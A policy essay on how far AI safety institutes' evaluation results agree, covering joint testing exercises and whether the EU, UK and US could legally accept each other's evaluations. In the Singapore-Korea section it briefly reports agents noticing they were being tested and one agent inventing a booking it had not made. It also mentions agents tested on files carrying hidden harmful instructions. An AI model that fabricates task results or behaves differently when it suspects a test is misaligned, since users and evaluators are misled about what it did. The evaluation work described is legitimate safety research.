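The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have measured how far results can differ when two evaluators try to run the same test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday tasks, such as arranging a meeting with another company without revealing that the agent's employer is thinking of suing that company. Each institute designed six tasks, and both ran all 12 on the same three models, ten times per task. They used the same criteria and the same language model as a judge.

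But each institute built its own testing software. Singapore stopped an agent after 60 steps, and Korea after 150 messages. Korea connected some agents to live services that Singapore simulated. Both used another language model to play the user. In Singapore's tests this model took turns with the agent, while in Korea's the agent had to decide to consult it.

The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safe handling of data.

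| Model | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results differ by less than five percentage points, but the results for Model B on Singapore's tasks differ by 23 points. Chance may explain some of that gap, because each institute's 60 runs covered only six tasks, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. On correctness alone, Model B had the most perfect runs of the three models in Singapore's results and the fewest in Korea's. Two competent institutes would therefore have given opposite advice about Model B to someone choosing the most dependable agent for those tasks.

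The institutes also left out any run that reached its limit, which made a small difference. None did in Korea, but 17 of the 180 runs of Korea's tasks in Singapore did. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered Model C's score there from 19.2% to 16.7%.

Some of the variation came from the simulated user, which occasionally invented approvals or details outside the task, so two agents with the same assignment could have quite different conversations. Agents also sometimes noticed they were in a test. When a booking site failed to open, one agent decided it was in a demonstration and made up the reservation. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same tasks.

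### The joint US-UK tests of 2024

The American and British institutes had already tested two unreleased models together in late 2024. Their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their tests of o1, released on 5 December, covered the same areas except safeguards. UK AISI lists both evaluations among its publications.

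For o1, each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other. US AISI used public benchmarks in all three areas, including the 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark. UK AISI gave the model 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, and its own tests of software and AI development. Only US AISI reported results on biology. Cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA helped US AISI's experts review records of the agents' work.

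The model they received was an early version without all the planned safeguards, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release and published their report about two weeks after it, on 18 December. They warned that the results did not apply to other versions of o1.

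o1 compared better with other models in the American cyber test than in the British one. In the American test, it solved 45% of the tasks within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. In the British test, it solved 79% of the tasks meant for technical non-experts, while the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level of difficulty, o1 and the best comparison model each solved 46%. Someone who read only the American results might have thought that o1 was the best available model at hacking, although it did no better than an existing model in the British test. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but neither test could have replaced the other.

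The institutes continued to work together on methods and have written a joint paper on how to analyse evaluation logs, which the Network's guidance recommends. But testing the same unreleased model side by side may have become harder. If the White House did ask OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, the institutes could not have repeated the 2024 arrangement for those models.

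### The International Network

The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of official bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed its name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK coordinates its work in 2026. CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office can compare methods there, but the Network can't require any of them to adopt one.

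In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points the members agreed on, including stating the purpose of a test in advance, explaining the methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and reporting uncertainty. These points are sensible but rather general. Participants could not agree how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, or how much evaluators should disclose when details might help somebody misuse a model.

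The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers by individual members on the open questions. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons. The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and to ask which results would change a decision. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

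### The joint testing exercises

The Network has also run three joint exercises. The first, a pilot in San Francisco in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. In the second, in February 2025, members tested whether two open-weight models followed safety rules equally well in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led that exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

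The third exercise, whose results appeared in July 2025, tested agents and was the largest up to then. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the aim was to learn about methods rather than to rank models, and the published results do not name the models. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on hacking. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written.

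For the part on fraud and leaks, members gave two agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were open requests for help with a crime. In others, the agent had to read a file that contained a hidden harmful instruction. An agent passed if it behaved safely. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. For a few combinations of model and type of risk, the pass rate reached about 60% to 70%, compared with a high of about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversations. The models and topics were different, so this only weakly suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

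The results on grading are more useful for comparing evaluations. Two further models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers then checked the verdicts. One judge disagreed with the reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, usually because the judge was too lenient. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mention in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the reviewers could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have pulled them towards agreement, so the true difference could be larger. If one institute used a model to grade such a test and another used people, they might disagree on about a quarter of the cases even with identical agents and tasks.

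### The hacking tests of the third exercise

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the hacking tests that the AI Office, UK AISI and Australia ran. They tested two open models, Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed one setting at a time, and other network members, including Canada, Kenya and South Korea, helped to analyse the results.

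The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth on Cybench. Extra instructions to reason step by step didn't help. Removing one of the main tools had only a small effect, because the agents found other methods, such as running system commands from inside a Python program, though these used far more tokens. Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.

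Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. UK AISI's summary identifies it as Model F, but the full report by Seah and colleagues says it was Model E. The detailed figures support the full report, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

The number of attempts mattered because success often depended on luck. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so with 39. The uncertainty about the average success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can ever solve a task may have good reason to run more attempts.

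Some failures had little to do with the models' skill. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better model might have found another way to solve many of these tasks, but an institute that repaired the faults would probably have reported higher scores than one that did not.

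The exercise covered only two models and a few settings, and UK AISI acknowledges that its statistical power was limited. The finding that most settings made little difference may not apply to stronger models. Singapore and South Korea later ran a test that grew out of this exercise. It was a harder test of comparability because the two institutes did not share their software.

### Progress towards standards

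The guidance that the Network completed in July 2026 is the closest these institutes have to a common method. Under it, evaluators should record the model's version and provider, the code, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, how they combined the scores and whether safeguards were on. They should also keep complete logs. With these records, an outsider could at least see why two scores differ.

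The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly sets of questions. It leaves out safeguard testing, studies of human uplift and tests of how a model tends to behave. Agents are formally outside its scope too, although many of the practices apply to them. Evaluators are therefore much closer to a shared method for asking models questions about chemistry than to one for testing whether models can attack a simulated network.

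The document builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST acknowledges in the draft that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers automated benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, these work best for structured tasks with checkable answers and less well for tests that involve people. NIST has also published guidance on statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark results.

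Another NIST draft, open for comment until 16 September, contains templates for documenting models and datasets, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. The templates are for companies' public documents. They would make it easier to find out what a model is, but they do not give evaluators a common format for reporting their findings.

Formal standards are further away. ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company can meet it without anyone testing whether its model can write a computer worm. ISO and IEC have also been developing standards on testing AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have concentrated on high-risk AI systems because the Commission asked them to in 2023. Developers of general-purpose models still rely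 on the Code of Practice, which does not prescribe a particular test.

### Should common methods come first?

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues for standardisation. It says that more similar tests across legal systems would reduce companies' costs and make it easier for them to work across borders, even where one system is voluntary and another compulsory. It also calls for room for different languages and uses. The institutes in Singapore and South Korea shared their tasks, criteria and judge, but still disagreed widely about one model. Their results support closer alignment and also show how detailed a common method would have to be.

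A detailed standard can go out of date quickly. In July 2025 a budget of 2.5 million tokens looked generous, because doubling it barely changed the results of the two models in the third exercise. A year later, UK AISI estimated that the strongest models could handle cyber tasks of about two hours with that budget and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. If the Network had required the smaller budget, its members' results would have agreed but underestimated the length of task those models could handle by a factor of about seven. The participants in the exercise had warned that stronger models might need more tokens.

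Researchers have not settled which measure to use when a model's results keep improving as evaluators spend more, and METR (2026) was still discussing the question in July. METR suggests that a plain score is good enough if extra spending changes the results little, but that otherwise the measure must account for spending. It also expects many comparisons with human performance to become useless as models get very good. A standard written now might therefore specify the wrong measure as well as the wrong budget.

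The worry about poor tests is a good reason not to standardise settings but a weak reason not to standardise records. Institutes lose nothing by reporting their token budgets in the same way, even if the best budget changes every six months. Standards can also prescribe a procedure instead of a number. A rule to raise the budget until the score stops rising, and to publish the score at each budget, would have worked in both 2025 and 2026. But it would be expensive, since a run that uses 50 million tokens costs 20 times as much as one that uses 2.5 million. UK AISI is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

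The Network's guidance similarly recommends that evaluators grade outputs the same way whenever they compare models, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to find the most it can do. ISO's general draft guidance on writing requirements for conformity assessment also keeps requirements separate from test methods. Institutes could still repeat an old test with fixed settings to track changes over time, as UK AISI does with its shorter cyber tasks, provided nobody mistakes the result for the most the model can do.

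Institutes could also check their software by running the same open-weight model and comparing the results. This would help them find broken tools and badly worded tasks, but it would not give them a reliable way to convert one institute's scores into another's, because the gap between Singapore's and South Korea's scores was large for one model and small for the other two.

How much common methods matter also depends on the result. An agent that takes over a simulated network has shown it can do so, whatever budget another institute would have used, although someone still has to check the logs for cheating and for mistakes that made the task easier. Evaluators can therefore warn each other about a dangerous capability before they agree on common methods. A failure is much harder to interpret without knowing what tools, tokens and attempts the agent had, so common methods matter most when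 evaluators want to rank models or report that a model falls below a danger threshold.

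## Whether one jurisdiction can accept another's evaluation

Suppose UK AISI has spent a month testing a model's hacking skills, and the AI Office then wants to assess the same skills. The AI Office could treat the British report as one piece of evidence, or rely on it instead of running its own test. The EU could also recognise UK AISI as a body whose results it normally accepts, or sign a treaty with the UK that obliges each side to accept the other's results.

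EU law already allows officials to read a foreign evaluation report and rely on it if they think it is good enough. It has no procedure for recognising foreign evaluators of general-purpose models, and no treaty covers them. Better agreement on test methods would make accepting a foreign report safer, but it would not settle who may share the report or what legal weight it has.

### Reading a foreign report as evidence

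The AI Act does not limit where the Commission's evidence can come from. A signatory of the Code of Practice can attach a CAISI or UK AISI report to its Model Report, and Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include available external reports as far as confidentiality allows. A developer that hasn't signed can send such a report when it answers a request for information. Commission officials can also read whatever UK AISI publishes.

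Whether the AI Office in Brussels can see an unpublished report depends on the agreement between the institute and the developer. CAISI's agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they let a developer pass CAISI's findings to a foreign regulator. Results from classified tests could not go to the AI Office without the US government's permission. For ordinary commercial secrets, the institute and the developer could simply add a clause that lets the developer share the report with regulators. The clause should cover the whole report, because a developer that could choose extracts would be tempted to send only the reassuring ones.

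An institute that itself sends a report to the European Commission takes a different risk. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees that the Commission may disclose them to the other side under its rules on access to the file. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts might then read UK AISI's private test questions. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the document's importance for the developer's defence. An institute that did not want to rely on that exception might send only its scores, which would be much less useful without the records behind them.

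### Relying on a report instead of testing again

A foreign institute's test could count as the independent external evaluation that the Code requires, but the developer would still have to carry out its own evaluation and assess every systemic risk the test did not cover. The developer would also remain responsible to the Commission if the institute's test was poor.

The European Commission may want to avoid repeating work that somebody else has done well, and the Act encourages this. Article 92(1)(a), in the Commission's current text, allows a compliance evaluation only where the information from a formal request "is insufficient". If a developer answers the request with a thorough foreign report, the information may be sufficient, and the Commission would then have no ground for a compliance evaluation. The Act does not define "insufficient", so the Commission would decide first and the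 EU courts could review its decision.

A foreign report would help most if it addressed the question the AI Office had asked. Suppose officials doubt a company's claim that its model gives little help with biological weapons. A CAISI report might settle the matter if CAISI had tested the same version of the model with its safeguards removed and included complete records of the runs. It would not help officials who wanted to know how the company had tested for manipulation.

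Even a report on the right risk may not settle whether the developer has complied with the Act, which requires the developer to evaluate its model. If UK AISI found a model harmless but the company that built it had done almost no testing, the company would still have broken the law.

A foreign report cannot prevent an evaluation of systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b), because that power applies even when the existing information is sufficient. A report might still narrow the evaluation. Access must suit the evaluation's purpose, so a developer could argue that officials who already have good evidence on cyber risk do not need the model's weights to study that risk again.

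US or UK reliance on European evaluations would have less legal effect than the reverse. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI imposes a testing duty that a European evaluation could satisfy. Either could already skip a test after reading the AI Office's results, without an agreement. The NSA would find a European report harder to use, because the NSA's threshold rests on classified benchmarks.

### Recognising the institute

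If the EU recognised a foreign institute, officials would examine its competence once and then normally accept its results. The AI Act has such a system, but for products other than frontier models. Under Article 39, a body from a non-EU country can do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Under such an agreement, a Canadian body could certify a biometric system for sale in the EU.

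Article 39 does not apply to frontier models because the Act provides no certificate for them that a foreign body could issue. Its chapter on general-purpose models does not provide for conformity assessment and gives notified bodies no role. If a company built a frontier model into a biometric product, a notified body might examine the product, but its certificate would not cover the model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

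The AI Office's planned scoring system for external evaluators could come close to recognition. If UK AISI received a high score, developers would know in advance that the AI Office considered it qualified and independent. They still would not know whether the AI Office would accept a particular result, since a good institute can run a hurried test. The Commission has not announced whether government institutes may apply for a score.

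The Commission could also appoint a foreign institute, or some of its staff, to carry out an evaluation under Article 92. The institute's agreements with developers would count in the independence test but would not automatically disqualify it. Although UK AISI and CAISI do not need fees from developers, they rely on developers' goodwill to get the next model, which could make them reluctant to embarrass a company on the Commission's behalf. The regulation also lists shared "resources" among the ties to consider, and these might include free access and engineering help that a developer gives an institute.

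These ties seem less worrying than a large contract with a single company. An institute that depends equally on several developers has little reason to favour one, although it may be too lenient with all of them.

Confidentiality could be a bigger obstacle than independence. Experts who work for the Commission must protect the developer's secrets and observe the duty of professional secrecy in Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty. UK AISI normally gives its findings to British ministers, and CAISI shares feedback with American security agencies. If either institute worked for the Commission, it would have to withhold what it learned from the government that funds it. Few governments would accept that if the test revealed a serious danger to their country, so before the work began, the Commission would probably need an agreement on who could see the results.

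### What a treaty would change

Only a treaty could oblige the Commission to accept a foreign result that its officials wanted to check. International agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU laws such as the AI Act. A treaty could therefore limit the Commission's use of Article 92, or create an equivalent of Article 39 for general-purpose models, without an amendment to the Act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to authorise the negotiations and approve the treaty. The European Parliament would probably have to consent too.

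A memorandum between the AI Office and UK AISI would be quicker but could not bind the Commission to accept UK evaluations. It might also need the Council's approval. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have obtained that approval before signing a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland. That memorandum concerned Swiss payments to EU countries, a much more political subject than test methods, so the ruling may not apply to a purely technical arrangement.

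### Chemicals: accepting data but not decisions

Governments solved a similar problem for chemicals in 1981. Companies had been repeating the same safety tests, many on animals, for regulators in different countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set up the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which requires members to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. Several countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have also joined the system.

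The test guidelines describe how to run a particular test, such as one for whether a substance irritates the skin. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory works, and requires a written plan for each study, a named person in charge, an internal quality check, and an archive of the original records. Regulators introduced such rules in the 1970s after American investigators found that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had faked results.

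Each member country inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies. Experts from other countries review how well the inspectors do their job. A Japanese regulator can therefore trust a study from a German laboratory without visiting it.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme, which is built around this system, saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. A similar system for frontier AI would save far less, because there are perhaps a dozen developers with a few models each, while the chemical industry sells thousands of substances. An inspection system of the same size would be hard to justify by cost savings alone.

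The system's most useful feature for AI is that regulators share data but make their own decisions. The EU banned outdoor use of three common insecticides in 2018 to protect bees, while American farmers can still use them. Similarly, the AI Office could accept CAISI's records of what a model did in a chemistry test and still conclude that the risk was too high for the European market.

### The transatlantic agreement of 1998

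The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six areas, including telecommunications equipment, electrical safety, medical devices and medicines. For most of these products, each side kept its own rules but agreed to let bodies on the other side check compliance with them. An American laboratory could test a telephone against European requirements, and European authorities would accept the certificate.

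The mutual recognition agreement between the US and the EU worked fairly well for telecommunications equipment and poorly where an American agency did not trust the European bodies. For electrical safety, the US workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself. The part on medical devices never worked properly either. Trade negotiators had signed the agreement, but that did not change what the agencies responsible for safety were willing to accept.

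For medicines, each side planned to rely on the other's factory inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to decide whether each EU country's inspectorate was as good as its own, and the original deadline passed without a working system. A new annex followed in 2017, after American officials had begun observing how European authorities audited each other's inspectorates. The FDA finished recognising the member states' inspectorates in July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement.

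The annex still lets either side carry out its own inspection when it sees a need. Its history suggests that learning whether a foreign authority does good work takes the most time. If the AI Office and UK AISI wanted to recognise each other's results in a few years, they could start by observing each other's tests now.

The EU and Britain have a narrower arrangement of this kind in their trade agreement, under which each accepts the other's inspections of medicine factories. The agreement does not require the EU to accept British tests of individual batches of medicine, although Britain has chosen to accept European ones. Britain could likewise choose to rely on the AI Office's evaluations without asking for anything in return.

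### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

An aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States has applied since 2011. The authority responsible for the manufacturer certifies a new design, and the other authority "validates" the certificate. Validation focuses on new or unusual features and on differences between the two sets of rules, so European officials do not re-examine every part of a Boeing aircraft.

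Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, showed the danger of such reliance. The American authority had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had not understood how a flight control system could push the aircraft's nose down. European officials had relied on the American certificate. After the second crash, the European authority grounded the aircraft and reviewed it independently, including with test flights. It let the 737 MAX return to service in January 2021, about two months after the American authority did.

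The European authority could recheck the aircraft because it had kept its own engineers and test pilots. If the AI Office relied on foreign institutes until it no longer had people who could test a model, it could not recheck the model itself when a foreign evaluation turned out to be wrong. Mutual recognition is therefore a poor reason to abandon the EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

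The table compares the conditions that make these systems work with the present state of frontier AI evaluation.

| Condition | Systems that depend on it | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The parties agree on test methods | Chemicals; to a large extent aviation | Partly: the International Network has guidance for automated tests, but not yet for agents or safeguards |
| Public authorities inspect the work | All three | No: the AI Office plans to score evaluators, which is not the same as inspecting their tests |
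| Each side has examined the other's authority | Medicines and aviation; for chemicals, through OECD reviews | No: joint exercises have compared results, but nobody has reviewed a whole institute |
| Both sides have binding safety rules | All three | No: only the EU has a binding duty to evaluate the model |
| The tested product stays the same, or changes under control | All three | Rarely: a developer may produce a stronger checkpoint within weeks |
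| Authorities can exchange confidential records | Medicines and aviation | Partly: UK AISI and CAISI have done so, but the AI Office has no comparable public agreement with either |
| A regulator can still question a result | All three | Yes: Article 92 already gives the Commission this power |

The lack of binding rules in Britain and America matters less for sharing test data than for accepting an institute's evaluations in general. The result of testing a model on chemistry is just as accurate if the developer volunteered for the test. But under a voluntary system, the institute has no right to demand the correct version of the model, enough time to test it or the original records, so a foreign regulator has to check each time whether the developer provided them.

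A more serious problem is that models change quickly. A developer can train its model further or give it new tools after an evaluation, whereas a chemical does not become more toxic after a laboratory has tested it. Acceptance would have to apply to a specific version and end when the developer made a significant change. A short digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of the weights, but the evaluation report would also have to list the prompts, filters and tools around the model, because they affect what it can do.

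Automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge come closest to meeting the conditions, and officials can check their records fairly quickly. Cyber tests with agents and tests of safeguards would be a bad place to start.

### Equivalence in American state law

California can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own under its frontier AI law, SB 53. The law has applied since January 2026 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard, and does so, then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules.

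If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it breaks California law. The state can therefore give legal force to otherwise voluntary federal guidance. The EU could similarly let a developer use a CAISI test for part of its evaluation duty, provided the developer first committed to CAISI's conditions and accepted that breaking them would breach EU law.

The California provision, however, covers only incident reports and federal standards, so it does not help a developer that wants to use a European evaluation. Legislators rewrote New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow the California law closely. Both laws mainly require a developer to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents. Neither requires a government test that a UK AISI report could replace.

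Illinois's SB 315 leaves even less room for substitution, because it requires an annual audit of the company's compliance with Illinois's own rules. An auditor could use a CAISI or UK AISI report as evidence that the company's claims about a model were accurate, but would still have to check whether the company had followed its safety procedures during the year.

### Proposals for the EU and Britain

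*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025) is the most detailed plan for cooperation between the AI Office and UK AISI. It sorts the two bodies' tasks by how closely they should work together. It proposes that they recognise each other's evaluation results, perhaps starting with a memorandum of understanding. It also suggests clear policies on who evaluates which systems, regular meetings to interpret results, joint tests of models after release, and a consistent way to accredit evaluation developers.

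The plan would also divide some of the research. UK AISI would lead on new methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office would work on standard evaluation frameworks and fit them into regulation. Thurnherr and colleagues think UK AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be particularly useful to the AI Office and to developers that need to show they comply with the AI Act. Automated tests for these risks are also the easiest to compare.

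Thurnherr and colleagues propose selective recognition, in which Britain and the EU would still do some work separately. Sharing the results of a sensitive national security test before a model's release gives an attacker more places to steal them from. Britain and the EU may also want different risk thresholds. When a method is still uncertain, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that both bodies interpret the results independently, so that one can notice what the other has missed.

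When the paper was written, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had done no technical evaluations, so recognition would have meant the EU accepting British results and offering none in exchange. The AI Office has since helped to run joint hacking tests and gained the power to order access to models. It now has more to offer, but developers who share models with UK AISI also have more reason to worry about the AI Office.

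The EU and Britain took a first political step at their summit on 20 November 2026. According to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, paragraph 54 of the summit statement commits them to a Digital Partnership in areas that "could cover" AI security and safety. They plan to launch it in early 2027. ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that they have not settled its structure and quotes the statement's promise of "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". So each side intends to keep making its own rules. That would still allow them to share test data, as the chemicals system shows, but it makes a duty to accept each other's conclusions unlikely.

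The same summit produced mutual recognition in another field. The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* reports that the EU and the UK have finished negotiating a link between their carbon markets. Each side would recognise the other's emission allowances, and they aim to start in 2028. An allowance is much easier to recognise than an AI evaluation because it represents one tonne of carbon dioxide in both markets, and both sides legally require polluters to hold enough allowances to cover their emissions.

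Earlier digital partnerships suggest that recognition can follow, though slowly. The EU signed partnerships with Singapore and Canada in 2023, and two years later had agreed with each only to work towards mutual recognition of digital identity systems, according to Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet*. The subject can also be sensitive in Britain, where Prime Minister Burnham had to assure Parliament three days after the summit that the country was not joining the EU's digital identity wallet.

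Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States, described in the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, covered joint tests and shared access to models. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Canadian institutes will share good evaluation practice and explore coordinated evaluations. A fuller text of the partnership, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, includes a plan for interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. This wording resembles mutual recognition, but it applies to security practices, and the two governments do not promise to accept each other's evaluation results. A November statement with Norway, published as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, covers only the exchange of knowledge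 and practice on testing.

### What sharing could cost UK AISI

An agreement to exchange results automatically would be riskier for UK AISI than for the AI Office. Companies let UK AISI look for weaknesses in their models partly because it cannot punish them. If its findings went straight to the AI Office, they could become evidence in proceedings for a fine, and developers might stop volunteering for tests.

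*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute's early access to models is under threat. Washington can also threaten that access. In September, there were reports that the White House wanted new models kept from British testers. In October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the US policy.

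Narayan did not treat the matter as settled for good, telling reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, UK AISI had disclosed in September that Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. If American officials feared that British results would end up with a European regulator, they would have another reason to restrict access. Britain might have to choose between a closer arrangement with Brussels and its relationship with Washington.

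The Commission and UK AISI could avoid much of this problem by treating methods and findings differently. They could freely exchange test designs, software and lessons about mistakes. They would share findings about a particular unreleased model only with the developer's consent, or when the findings revealed an urgent danger to the public. The Commission could also promise not to seek a fine over a weakness that a voluntary test had found and the developer had repaired before release. It would lose some evidence by doing so, but would preserve the voluntary tests that produce that evidence.

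### Calls for an international agreement

A wider agreement could reduce the need for separate deals between every pair of institutes. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission for more control over frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they want mandatory tests before release and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access. Under their proposal, governments would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

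The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Most countries have no institute that could test a frontier model, so they would have to accept results from elsewhere without offering their own, and the recognition would not be mutual. An international body could help them judge which results to trust, much as the OECD's reviews help chemical regulators.

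According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build nearly all of the strongest models. The other countries could still agree on what a test report should contain, but they could make an American developer hand over an unreleased model only if the developer wanted to sell in their markets. They would have no power over a model it used only in the United States.

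EU digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which summarises a Politico report, says the ministers called for a global agreement, but their quoted remarks vary more than that suggests. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and promote an international agreement. Estonia's minister asked for a "global understanding" of new risks, while Poland's emphasised investment and Germany's said Europe needed to catch up in building advanced models. None of the reported remarks dealt with recognising test results.

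Tanács wants governments to go beyond studies and declarations and turn companies' voluntary commitments into government measures, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The experts in Hungary's proposed Frontier AI Safety Team could assess a model's risks while a company was still developing and testing it, and could slow or stop its development if necessary. Other governments would find it far harder to accept evaluators with that much power than a team that only wrote reports, particularly if EU officials wanted to stop a project in California.

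The sovereignty objection is that a government that accepts a foreign evaluation gives up some control over what it knows about a model, and a government that accepts a foreign order to stop gives up control over its industry. President Trump has rejected calls for a coordinated global approach to regulation. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said in Brussels that some parts of the world regard AI safety as their own affair and that she disagrees, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Her argument is reasonable, since a model that an American company trains at home can damage a French hospital. That gives France a reason to want information about the model, but it does not oblige the United States to provide it.

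An agreement limited to information would therefore have a better chance than one that let foreign officials stop a model. Governments could agree to identify the tested version, keep the original records for a fixed time, and warn each other quickly about severe dangers. Each would keep its own laws and decide whether to test again. EU leaders will discuss AI again at a meeting in Alden Biesen, Belgium, on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, and could consider such an agreement there.
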